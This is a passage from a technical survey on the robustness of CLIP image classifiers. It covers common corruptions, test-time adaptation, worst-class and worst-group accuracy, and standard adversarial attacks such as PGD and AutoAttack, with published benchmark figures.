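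Whether convolutional or transformer CLIP encoders do better depends on the type of corruption. On ImageNet-C, the convolutional ResNet-101 scores 32.1% averaged over severities, far below the transformer ViT-B/16. But Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) found in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* that convolutional CLIP encoders were more stable than transformers under "3D" corruptions, a different set that includes effects such as focusing on near objects.

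### How far the image vector moves

Zero-shot CLIP compares an image's vector with fixed text vectors, so a corruption can change the prediction only by moving the image vector. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured this movement. They take an image x, apply a perturbation P at several strengths k, and find the smallest ball that contains all the resulting vectors. Its radius is

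$$r(x) = \min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \|f(P(x,k)) - c\|_2$$

where f is the image encoder, with its output scaled to length one, and c is the centre of the ball. The original image counts as one of the versions. If the vector never moves, the radius is 0, and if the vectors point in directions that cancel out, it is 1. Taking the largest angle between any two vectors would be simpler, but three vectors spaced evenly around a circle would then score 0.75 rather than 1. In practice, five evenly spaced strengths per perturbation gave a good enough estimate.

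For ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, the average radius was 0.084 under JPEG compression and 0.108 under defocus blur. Two vectors in a ball of radius 0.108 are at most 0.216 apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.97. But a movement of this length can change the similarity to a class description by as much as 0.2, depending on its direction. In the earlier example, the descriptions of a cat and a dog were only 0.03 apart.

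Glass blur lowered ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet the most, by 9.4 points, from 68.4% to 59.0%. Defocus blur lowered it by 8.3 points, frost by 7.0, JPEG compression by 3.3 and Gaussian noise by 2.4. Liu and colleagues chose strengths meant to resemble ordinary image editing and averaged the results across them, which is why noise reduced accuracy much less in their tests than it does in ImageNet-C.

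Across the nine perturbations, average radius correlated closely with lost accuracy (0.92 on ImageNet and 0.94 on Food101), though nine is a small sample. The simpler measure based on the largest angle correlated about as closely (0.91 and 0.94). The radius is a poor guide for choosing between models. ViT-L/14 had a larger radius than ViT-B/16 under every perturbation, yet it is 15 points more accurate on ImageNet-C at severity 5.

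A small radius is not enough by itself either. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on 20,000 unlabelled images to bring the vectors of clean and perturbed images together. With no other constraint, the radius shrank to 0.01 and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.16%, because an encoder can meet this objective by giving every image nearly the same vector. Adding a term that kept the vectors of clean images near where they were before fine-tuning gave a radius of 0.06 and a clean accuracy of 67.99%.

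*Mint* (2025) finds that the spread between CLIP's embeddings of different images collapses under corruption. The encoder also encodes the corruption, which all the damaged images share, and this dilutes the features that distinguish classes. For example, the embeddings of a cat photo and a dog photo become more alike because both photos are noisy.

### What an average over corruptions hides

Average accuracy describes a user who meets each corruption equally often. It doesn't tell how many images CLIP would classify correctly whichever corruption occurred. In this made-up example, five images each go through four corruptions:

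| Image | Noise | Blur | Fog | JPEG | Correct under all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | correct | correct | no |
| 2 | correct | wrong | correct | correct | no |
| 3 | correct | correct | wrong | correct | no |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | wrong | no |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | yes |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Accuracy is 80% under each of the four corruptions, but only one image in five is classified correctly under all of them. If image 1 had been misclassified under all four and the other images under none, accuracy under each corruption would still be 80%, but four images in five would be classified correctly throughout. Mean and worst-case accuracy across corruptions therefore don't determine how many images are classified correctly under every corruption.

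The share of images that a model classifies correctly under every corruption cannot exceed its accuracy on the worst one, so published averages for each corruption give an upper limit. For ViT-B/16 at severity 5, that limit is 37.9% on CIFAR-10-C, where mean accuracy across corruptions is 61.2%, and 11.2% on ImageNet-C, where the mean is 24.5%. The true shares could be much lower, and finding them requires the results for each image.

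In *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation*, Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues (2024) tested anomaly segmentation, which means marking the defective pixels in photographs of manufactured objects, so their scores are not classification accuracies. For each image, they used up to 200 optimisation steps to search for the changes in rotation, hue and saturation that most increased the segmentation error. Rotation could be up to 90 degrees either way, and the defects stayed visible to a person.

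With a ViT-B/16+ encoder on the MVTec dataset, the search over combinations of all three changes, chosen separately for each image, reduced the score for overlap with the defective regions from 64.2 to 23.6. It reduced the score for ranking defective pixels above sound ones from 80.1 to 59.8. Applying the same rotation to all images changed this second score by at most about 10 points for any object, and applying the same hue shift changed it by at most about 15. The larger drop in the search is only partly due to choosing the changes separately for each image, because the search also combined them. The search may have missed worse combinations.

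### Adapting to the corruption during testing

BATCLIP, the method that Maharana and colleagues propose, adjusts CLIP to a corruption using the unlabelled test images themselves. It works through the images in batches:

1. CLIP classifies the batch, and BATCLIP treats the predictions as provisional labels.
2. For each predicted class c, BATCLIP averages the image vectors into a prototype v̄_c.
3. One gradient step updates the LayerNorm parameters of both encoders, about 0.044% of CLIP's weights.
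4. The updated model moves on to the next batch, and returns to its original weights when the type of corruption changes.

The gradient step minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\bar v_c\cdot w_c - \sum_{c\neq l}\big(1-\cos(\bar v_c,\bar v_l)\big)$$

The first term is the entropy of the predictions, which is low when CLIP is confident. The second pulls each prototype towards its class's text vector w_c. The third pushes the prototypes of different classes apart, which directly counters the collapse that *Mint* describes.

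At severity 5 with ViT-B/16, BATCLIP raised mean accuracy from 61.16% to 73.85% on CIFAR-10-C, from 35.79% to 42.09% on CIFAR-100-C and from 24.51% to 30.72% on ImageNet-C. Under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, the gain was 23 points. Nearly all of the mean gain on CIFAR-10-C comes from the term that pushes the prototypes apart, which reached 73.16% on its own. Updating the text encoder as well as the image encoder, which Maharana and colleagues present as the main idea, added about one point.

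Adapting a model only by minimizing entropy, which makes its predictions more confident, can lower accuracy. TENT, an older method that does this, cut accuracy under the same noise from 37.92% to 15.49%. When most predictions are wrong, making the model more confident reinforces its mistakes. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that adapting to severe noise with TENT also moves the image vectors far from those of images with other corruptions.

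BATCLIP's results depend on favorable batches of images. Each batch held 200 images for the CIFAR datasets and 64 for ImageNet-C, all with the same corruption, and someone must know when the corruption changes in order to reset the model. Each batch also needs a mixture of classes. If a batch contained only cats, any that CLIP mistook for dogs would form a second prototype, and the loss would push the two groups apart. A user with a single damaged photograph gets no benefit. The adapted model may also do worse on clean images. After adaptation to pixelation, accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.1% to 74.74%.

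Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, ran more than 20 such methods in one codebase, and got a similar gain for BATCLIP on ImageNet-C. These are some of their results for ViT-B/16:

| Method | What it updates | ImageNet-C | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 25.51 | 57.20 |
| TDA | a cache of test images | 27.86 | 58.50 |
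| TPS | class vectors | 27.43 | 63.01 |
| BATCLIP | LayerNorm in both encoders | 30.91 | 57.46 |
| SAR | normalisation layers, using reliable images | 31.62 | 57.47 |
| DeYO | normalisation layers, also using image patches | 34.98 | 57.86 |

Adjusting the normalisation layers helps with corruption because these layers control the scale of the values inside the network, which noise and blur disturb. It hardly helps with new sources of photographs. BATCLIP used 8.54 GiB of memory, compared with 0.75 GiB for zero-shot CLIP. TPS helps with new sources of photographs but hardly at all with corruption. Caches do even less for corrupted images. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), TDA, which uses a cache, scores 25.8% and zero-shot CLIP 25.7%.

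A newer method, from *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), reaches 77.91% on CIFAR-10-C, 53.29% on CIFAR-100-C and 36.08% on ImageNet-C. Even this method recovers only about a quarter of the accuracy CLIP loses on ImageNet under the strongest corruptions.

### Does few-shot adaptation help with corrupted images?

The figures so far are for CLIP without labelled images, and the evidence on few-shot classifiers is indirect. Wang, Jia and colleagues learned prompts from ImageNet's training set, far more data than 16 images per class. The prompts raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy by 1.1 points and its average accuracy on ImageNet-C by 0.3 points. One would expect a smaller gain on corrupted images when the image encoder stays frozen, since new class vectors cannot restore information that the corrupted image's vector has lost.

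*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu et al., 2023) compared 11 adaptation methods, including LoRA, prompts and adapters, under 96 image corruptions. On the question-answering dataset VQAv2, full fine-tuning kept 84.9% of its clean accuracy and a single shared adapter kept 85.8%. This difference is small given how much the results varied between corruptions. More training data did not reliably improve robustness and sometimes reduced it.

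These results may not carry over to few-shot classification. The tasks were question answering, visual reasoning and captioning, and the model joined CLIP's image encoder to a language model that generated the answers. Training also used far more data than few-shot adaptation does, with 605,000 question-answer pairs from VQAv2 alone. A model can also guess some answers from the question without using the image, which a classifier choosing among class names cannot do.

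### Written words

Text printed on an image can make CLIP misclassify the object, because CLIP learned from captions to recognize written words as well as objects. Wang, Jia and colleagues tested this in 2024 by printing the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet validation image. CLIP's ViT-B/16 classified 45.59% of these images correctly and assigned 25.07% to the printed class. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 scored 80.05% and chose the printed class for only 0.02%, so the letters did little harm by covering the object. On CIFAR-10's tiny images, with the word printed four times, CLIP's accuracy fell to 9.51%, and it chose the printed class 89.84% of the time. Learned prompts made almost no difference on either dataset. Unlike computed pixel changes, this attack requires no knowledge of the model, only the name of another class on the user's list.

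## Which classes and groups fare worst behind a good average?

With no labelled images, CLIP's ViT-B/16 classifies about two thirds of ImageNet correctly, but almost none of the images in its ten worst classes. An average can also hide low accuracy on a group within a class, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Adapting CLIP with labelled images sometimes lowers accuracy on such groups by tens of percentage points while the average rises. Several methods recover most of this loss, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from training sets with far more than 16 images per class.

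### The worst classes

Worst-class accuracy is a model's accuracy on the class where it does worst. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, extend this to the average of the k lowest class accuracies:

$$\text{Worst@}k = \frac{1}{k}\min_{|K|=k}\sum_{i\in K}\text{Acc}_i$$

Here Acc_i is the accuracy on class i, and K is any set of k classes. The table gives their zero-shot results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and on 11 other datasets, nine of which belong to the standard few-shot benchmark. CPE is the method they propose.

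| Dataset and class descriptions | Worst 1 | Worst 5 | Worst 10 | Worst 20 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class name only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 64.1 |
| ImageNet, one template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 66.8 |
| ImageNet, average of templates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet, CPE | not given | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 67.7 |
| 11 datasets, one template | 5.8 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 31.5 | 63.3 |
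| 11 datasets, average of templates | 10.1 | 18.3 | 26.4 | 34.5 | 65.7 |
| 11 datasets, CPE | 12.5 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 35.1 | 65.9 |

Ten classes make up only 1% of ImageNet, so they hardly affect overall accuracy. Averaging many templates raised overall accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes from 3.2% to 1.2%. ViT-L/14, a larger encoder, still scores 2.8% on its worst ten classes with one template, compared with 73.5% overall.

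To find weak classes, Shao and colleagues compute H_ij, the average cosine similarity between images of class i and the description of class j. The matching margin of class i is then

$$\text{CMM}_i = H_{ii} - \max_{j\neq i} H_{ij}$$

A small or negative margin means that another description fits the images about as well as the right one, or better. Since a user of zero-shot CLIP has no labels, Shao and colleagues group the images by CLIP's own predictions. An image then counts towards class i only if description i fits it best, so the margin can't be negative. The margin can reveal classes that CLIP predicts only narrowly over others, but it may miss a class whose images CLIP confidently assigns to another.

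CPE uses the language model GPT-3 to write fuller descriptions of the tenth of classes with the smallest margins, and it favours templates that give the weakest classes larger margins. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the descriptions on ImageNet, where accuracy on the worst ten classes is 5.2% with them and 1.6% without. With 50 test images per class, 5.2% is 26 correct images out of 500, compared with 16 for a single template, so these classes remain practically unusable. On the other datasets, CPE raised worst-class accuracy by 2.4 points over averaged templates with ViT-B/16, but by only 0.3 with ViT-L/14.

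Training can also create weak classes if some classes have fewer images than others. *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that prompt learning then tends to overfit common classes and underfit rare ones. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) recovers part of the lost accuracy by using a different description at test time than in training. A few-shot support set avoids this imbalance between classes, but images within a class can still be very unevenly distributed.

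### Groups within a class

A group usually pairs a class with another attribute, such as the background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all groups:

$$A_{\text{group}} = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

where n_g is the number of test images in group g. The best-known test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined photographs of birds with new backgrounds, so that about 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used nothing but the background would be right on about 95% of the training images and wrong on all 56 of these.

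CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, poses a similar problem. The task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, compared methods on these and other datasets. In Living-17, the groups are kinds of animal within a broader class, such as gibbons and gorillas among apes. CIFAR-10.02 mixes images from two sources. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, for CLIP's ResNet-50.

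| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 39.1 / 69.9 |
| Linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 51.3 / 77.7 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 70.7 / 94.0 | 68.8 / 86.0 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 62.0 / 90.9 | 60.7 / 80.9 |

On CelebA, the linear probe raised average accuracy by 13 points and lowered worst-group accuracy by 62 points. Nothing similar happened on Living-17, where the groups within a class are about the same size, so a model gains little by sacrificing accuracy on one of them.

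The zero-shot figures depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024) tried several templates for CelebA with ViT-L/14. Worst-group accuracy was 28.8% with "a photo of blond" and its negation, but 77.9% with "photo of a blond people" and its negation. A method's gain over zero-shot CLIP can therefore depend as much on the template as on the method.

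A few-shot support set may contain no images from the rare group. If a user draws 16 waterbirds at random from the training set, the chance that none of them is on land is about 44%. Reweighting the images can't help in that case.

### Contrastive adapters

Zhang and Ré noticed that when a group has low accuracy, its image vectors tend to lie far from those of other groups in the same class. An ordinary adapter pulls each image towards its class's text vector. A contrastive adapter also pulls images of the same class towards each other, as follows:

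1. CLIP computes and stores the vectors of all training images, then classifies them zero-shot.
2. Within each class, the images that CLIP gets wrong stand in for the neglected group and become the anchors. Images that it gets right are the positives.
3. The negatives for each anchor are the most similar images from other classes, which are the ones it is easiest to confuse with.
4. A small two-layer network trains on the stored vectors to bring anchors closer to positives and push them away from negatives.

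With h for the network's output, scaled to length one, the loss for an anchor u is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(u) = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{\exp(h(u)\cdot h(p)/\tau)}{\exp(h(u)\cdot h(p)/\tau)+\sum_{m}\exp(h(u)\cdot h(m)/\tau)}$$

where p runs over the P positives and m over the negatives. Training adds the usual cross-entropy with the text vectors, and repeats the images that CLIP got wrong until they are as numerous as the others.

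Across nine benchmarks, contrastive adapters raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot CLIP. The 56.0-point gain was on Living-17, where the ordinary adapter gained more, at 64.7 points. Contrastive training helps most when an attribute such as background or gender predicts the class in the training data. Zhang and Ré acknowledge that ordinary adapters worked better when the groups were balanced.

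Zhang and Ré trained this method on the full training sets, so it is not a 16-shot method. They used no group labels for training, but they chose its settings on validation images with group labels, and CelebA has almost 20,000 of these. When they trained on just 100 Waterbirds images, with only one from the smallest group, worst-group accuracy was still 20.8 points above zero-shot. That is encouraging for few-shot use, but Waterbirds has only two classes, so 100 images is an average of 50 per class.

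### Minimising the largest group loss

If the group of every training image is known, a more direct approach is to train on the worst group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues call this group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on one image and n_g is the number of training images in group g. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and the 56 waterbirds on land have little effect on that average.

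Group DRO can fail when the model is large enough to fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves almost nothing to minimise, even though accuracy on new images of the rare group may be poor. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on CelebA until it fitted the data, and worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. When they stopped training early, it was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training. A strong penalty on the size of the weights had a similar effect. Few-shot adaptation probably also needs early stopping or a strong weight penalty, since a model can easily fit 16 images per class.

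Labelling the background of every image is expensive, but CLIP can estimate it. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use CLIP to compare each image with descriptions of the possible attributes and assign a probability to each group. If CLIP gives a waterbird's background a 70% probability of being land, 70% of that image's loss counts towards waterbirds on land and 30% towards waterbirds on water. CLIP supplied only the group labels, and the classifier was a separate ResNet-50. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.4%, compared with 90.7% for group DRO with true labels and 87.6% when each image was assigned only to its most probable group.

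Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, use guessed groups to adapt CLIP itself. Their method, DPT, learns context vectors as CoOp does, but weights each image in group g in proportion to

$$w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

where N_g is the group's size and p̄_g is the average probability that the model gives to the correct class in that group. Small groups and difficult groups both receive more weight, and η sets how much difficulty matters. The weights are then rescaled so that each class has the same total. These are the results for ViT-L/14, again with worst-group accuracy first:

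| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 43.2 / 84.0 | 82.9 / 85.8 | 90.8 / 96.2 |
| CoOp | 58.4 / 90.8 | 23.9 / 94.4 | 90.8 / 96.6 |
| DPT, guessed groups | 86.5 / 90.2 | 88.4 / 89.7 | 93.8 / 96.0 |
| Group DRO on prompts, true groups | 87.4 / 91.9 | 88.9 / 91.0 | 92.8 / 96.3 |

On CelebA, DPT's average accuracy was about 5 points lower than CoOp's, but its worst-group accuracy was more than 64 points higher. DPT relies on CLIP's guesses about attributes such as the background, but these don't have to be very accurate. In the Waterbirds group where CLIP guessed worst, it identified the background correctly 72% of the time, yet replacing its guesses with true labels raised DPT's worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points. However, Jiang and colleagues trained on full training sets, not few-shot samples, and someone still has to know which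 attribute to ask about.

Pang and colleagues train an adapter without class labels. It adjusts CLIP's vectors so that CLIP can't classify them as, for example, male or female, while keeping them close to the originals. With ViT-B/32 on CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 70.6% to 79.2%. But when they described the attribute as "male" and "not male" instead of "male" and "female", worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%. The method needed about 2,000 images to beat zero-shot CLIP on CelebA.

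### Unknown groups and few labels

Some recent methods aim to work without a list of groups. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) introduces MARLA, which gives more weight to images whose correct class has a low predicted probability and uses these weights to find important directions among the image vectors. The paper reports higher worst-group accuracy even when no groups are known. Many methods that train without group labels, such as *ProME* (2026), still use group labels in the validation set to choose the final model.

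Brahma and Biswas (2025), in *Multiple Stochastic Prompt Tuning for Few-shot Adaptation under Extreme Domain Shift*, studied adaptation with 1 to 16 images per class. They found that the image vectors of one EuroSAT class can form several clusters, which a single text vector represents badly. Their method, MIST, learns two prompts per class and scores an image by the better match. It also draws the prompt vectors from a learned distribution to limit overfitting. With one image per class, MIST averaged 44.9% on four satellite, medical and plant-disease datasets, compared with 41.7% for MaPLe. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show whether accuracy improved on the smaller clusters. The standard few-shot benchmark has the same limitation.

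### Why this is not the attacker's worst case

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among groups of unaltered images, while accuracy against an attacker counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation. A model can therefore score high on either measure and low on the other.

Suppose a test set has 950 images of birds in their usual habitat and 50 of birds elsewhere. One classifier labels 90% of each group correctly, but an attacker limited to small perturbations can make it misclassify every image. Its worst-group accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy under attack is zero. A second classifier labels all 950 correctly even under the same attack, but gets the other 50 wrong even without an attack. Its worst-group accuracy is zero and its worst-case accuracy under attack is 95%.

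Improving adversarial robustness can even reduce robustness to natural distribution shift. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* studies linear regression with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which accompany it in the training data. When an attacker can change each input value by up to ε, the same kind of limit used for pixels in attacks on CLIP, adversarial training increases reliance on the spurious features if they have a larger scale than the core ones. Such an attacker can shift a linear model's output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A feature with a larger scale needs less weight to produce the same output, so relying on it reduces the shift an attacker can cause. If the background is that feature, adversarial training makes the model harder to attack but worse at recognising waterbirds on land.

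Methods for improving accuracy on the worst groups don't address attacks either. Jiang and colleagues say that DPT can only correct for attributes that CLIP recognises and that text can describe, which excludes adversarial perturbations. A user concerned with both problems has to measure each group's accuracy under attack. The lowest of those figures can be well below both worst-group accuracy on unaltered images and average accuracy under attack.

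## How is a worst-case perturbation found, and how far does accuracy fall?

An attack that changes each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range cuts the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of an undefended CLIP ViT-B/32 from 59.69% to 1.15%, and finding these changes takes only ten steps per image. Results for defended models are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on the attack's settings and because some defences disable the attack without making the model harder to fool.

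### The attacker's problem

An attacker who has CLIP's weights and the user's class descriptions can compute the same probabilities as the user. For an image x of class y, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that makes the true class least probable:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\log p(y \mid x+\delta)$$

This is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's inner workings. The assumption is realistic for CLIP because anyone can download its encoders, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. The class descriptions are also often easy to guess.

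Like a corruption, the attack can change the prediction only by moving the image vector. In the earlier example, the similarities were 0.28 for cat and 0.25 for dog, so the attacker has to close a gap of 0.03.

### Why tiny changes are enough

Let m be this gap, and let pixel values run from 0 to 1. The gradient g_i is the rate at which the gap changes with pixel value i. For small perturbations,

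$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The most harmful perturbation moves every input value by ε in the direction that lowers the gap, which reduces the gap by ε times the sum of all |g_i|. CLIP has 150,528 input values, so with ε = 1/255 the reduction is about 590 times the average |g_i|. An average of about 0.00005 is therefore enough to close the gap of 0.03.

At that gradient, moving a single value across its whole range would change the gap by only 0.00005. The attack works because it chooses the direction of each change so that all 150,528 small effects add up. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel and the gap would typically change by about 0.00008, almost 400 times less than under the attack. High accuracy under random noise is therefore no evidence that a model will stay accurate under attack.

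This calculation treats CLIP as linear within the budget, which is only approximately true, but experiments suggest that even smaller changes often suffice. Wang, Jia and colleagues ran DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, on 1,000 ImageNet images. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the median perturbation was 0.0009, about a quarter of 1/255. An ordinary image file can't store changes that small, so an attacker who has to save the image would need to change some values by a full 1/255. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

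### Projected gradient descent

The first-order calculation is itself an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. But the gradient changes as the image moves, so the best direction at the start may not be the best one later. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

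$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget or the valid range back to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction, after which it can only stay there or move back. Many versions start from a random point within the budget, and some repeat the search from several such points.

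The extra steps lower CLIP's accuracy further. In tests by Wang, Jia and colleagues at 8/255, FGSM left ViT-B/16 with 6.7% accuracy and the large ResNet-50x16 with 14.6%. A repeated version of the same attack reduced both to zero.

PGD can still stop at a perturbation that is not the worst one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points per image on small digit and photograph datasets. The perturbations it found were far apart, but nearly all raised the loss by similar amounts. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, more harmful perturbations could exist. The conjecture is less useful for a defence that makes the gradients unreliable.

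### What Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack add

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give two reasons why PGD can overestimate robustness: its fixed step size and its usual loss, the cross-entropy. With z_k for the score of class k, the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

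When the model is nearly certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient is tiny. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so its small size matters only if the computer rounds it to zero. CLIP's low temperature makes this rounding more likely. If the similarity gap between cat and dog were 0.2 instead of 0.03, the probability of dog would be about two in a billion.

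The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack uses the difference between scores, which doesn't have this problem. In its best-known form, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i,\ -\kappa\big)$$

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation, the second is the lead of the true class, and c sets their relative weight. With κ = 0, once another class has overtaken the true class, lowering the true class's score further doesn't reduce the second term. In the example, the lead is 28 − 25 = 3. The gradient of the lead doesn't shrink as CLIP becomes more confident.

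On undefended CLIP, the CW loss is no stronger than PGD's. Liu, Liu and colleagues used it with a pixel budget of 1/255 and reduced CLIP's average accuracy over eight datasets to 4.2%, compared with 2.9% under PGD on the same datasets. The CW loss is more useful for checking models whose high confidence might make PGD ineffective.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein propose, combines four attacks, and an image counts as correct only if it survives all of them:

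1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε. When progress slows, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a loss based on score differences, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful perturbation and also aims at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries.

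The loss in the second attack builds on the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so CLIP's temperature cancels out. If a third class had a similarity of 0.23, the ratio would be −0.03/0.05 = −0.6, whether one uses the similarities or the scores after division by the temperature.

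Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a final one.

### How far accuracy falls

These are the results of Liu, Liu and colleagues for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-B/32, under 10-step PGD at 1/255:

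| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69 | 1.15 |
| Caltech101 | 85.66 | 14.67 |
| OxfordPets | 87.44 | 1.04 |
| Flowers102 | 65.46 | 1.14 |
| FGVCAircraft | 20.10 | 0.00 |
| StanfordCars | 52.02 | 0.02 |
| SUN397 | 58.50 | 1.14 |
| Food101 | 83.88 | 0.70 |
| EuroSAT | 42.59 | 0.03 |
| DTD | 40.64 | 2.98 |
| Average | 59.60 | 2.29 |

CLIP can have high accuracy on clean images and still misclassify nearly all of them under attack. It is slightly more accurate on clean images from OxfordPets than on those from Caltech101, but under attack it correctly classifies only 1% of the OxfordPets images, compared with 15% of the Caltech101 images. This may be because the descriptions of two cat breeds are more alike than those of two unrelated objects, so a smaller change to the image would be enough to change the prediction.

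At 4/255, 100-step PGD reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy from an average of 61.4% across eight datasets to 0.0% on each. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked three larger encoders, ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, with two parts of AutoAttack at 2/255. The encoders' ImageNet accuracy also fell to 0.0%, from between 76% and 78%.

CLIP also loses most of its advantage on images from other sources. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2025) used PGD on the shifted versions of ImageNet, and accuracy fell from 65.3% to 6.1% on ImageNet-R, from 39.7% to 5.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 30.3% to 0.0% on ImageNet-A. Its results on the ordinary datasets match the table above, which suggests that it used the same model and budget.

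### Is CLIP easier to fool than an ImageNet classifier?

Wang, Jia and colleagues compared CLIP with classifiers of the same architecture trained on ImageNet's labels. In each cell, the first figure is for the ImageNet-trained model and the second is for CLIP. The NES attack estimates gradients from the model's outputs, without access to its weights.

| Encoder | Median smallest perturbation (DeepFool) | Accuracy under FGSM, 8/255 | Accuracy under NES, 8/255 |
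|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0020 / 0.0002 | 8.3 / 5.9 | 57.9 / 30.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.0022 / 0.0003 | 8.4 / 8.6 | 57.5 / 36.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0049 / 0.0008 | 22.0 / 10.2 | 72.0 / 41.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0040 / 0.0009 | 16.1 / 6.7 | 75.5 / 42.8 |

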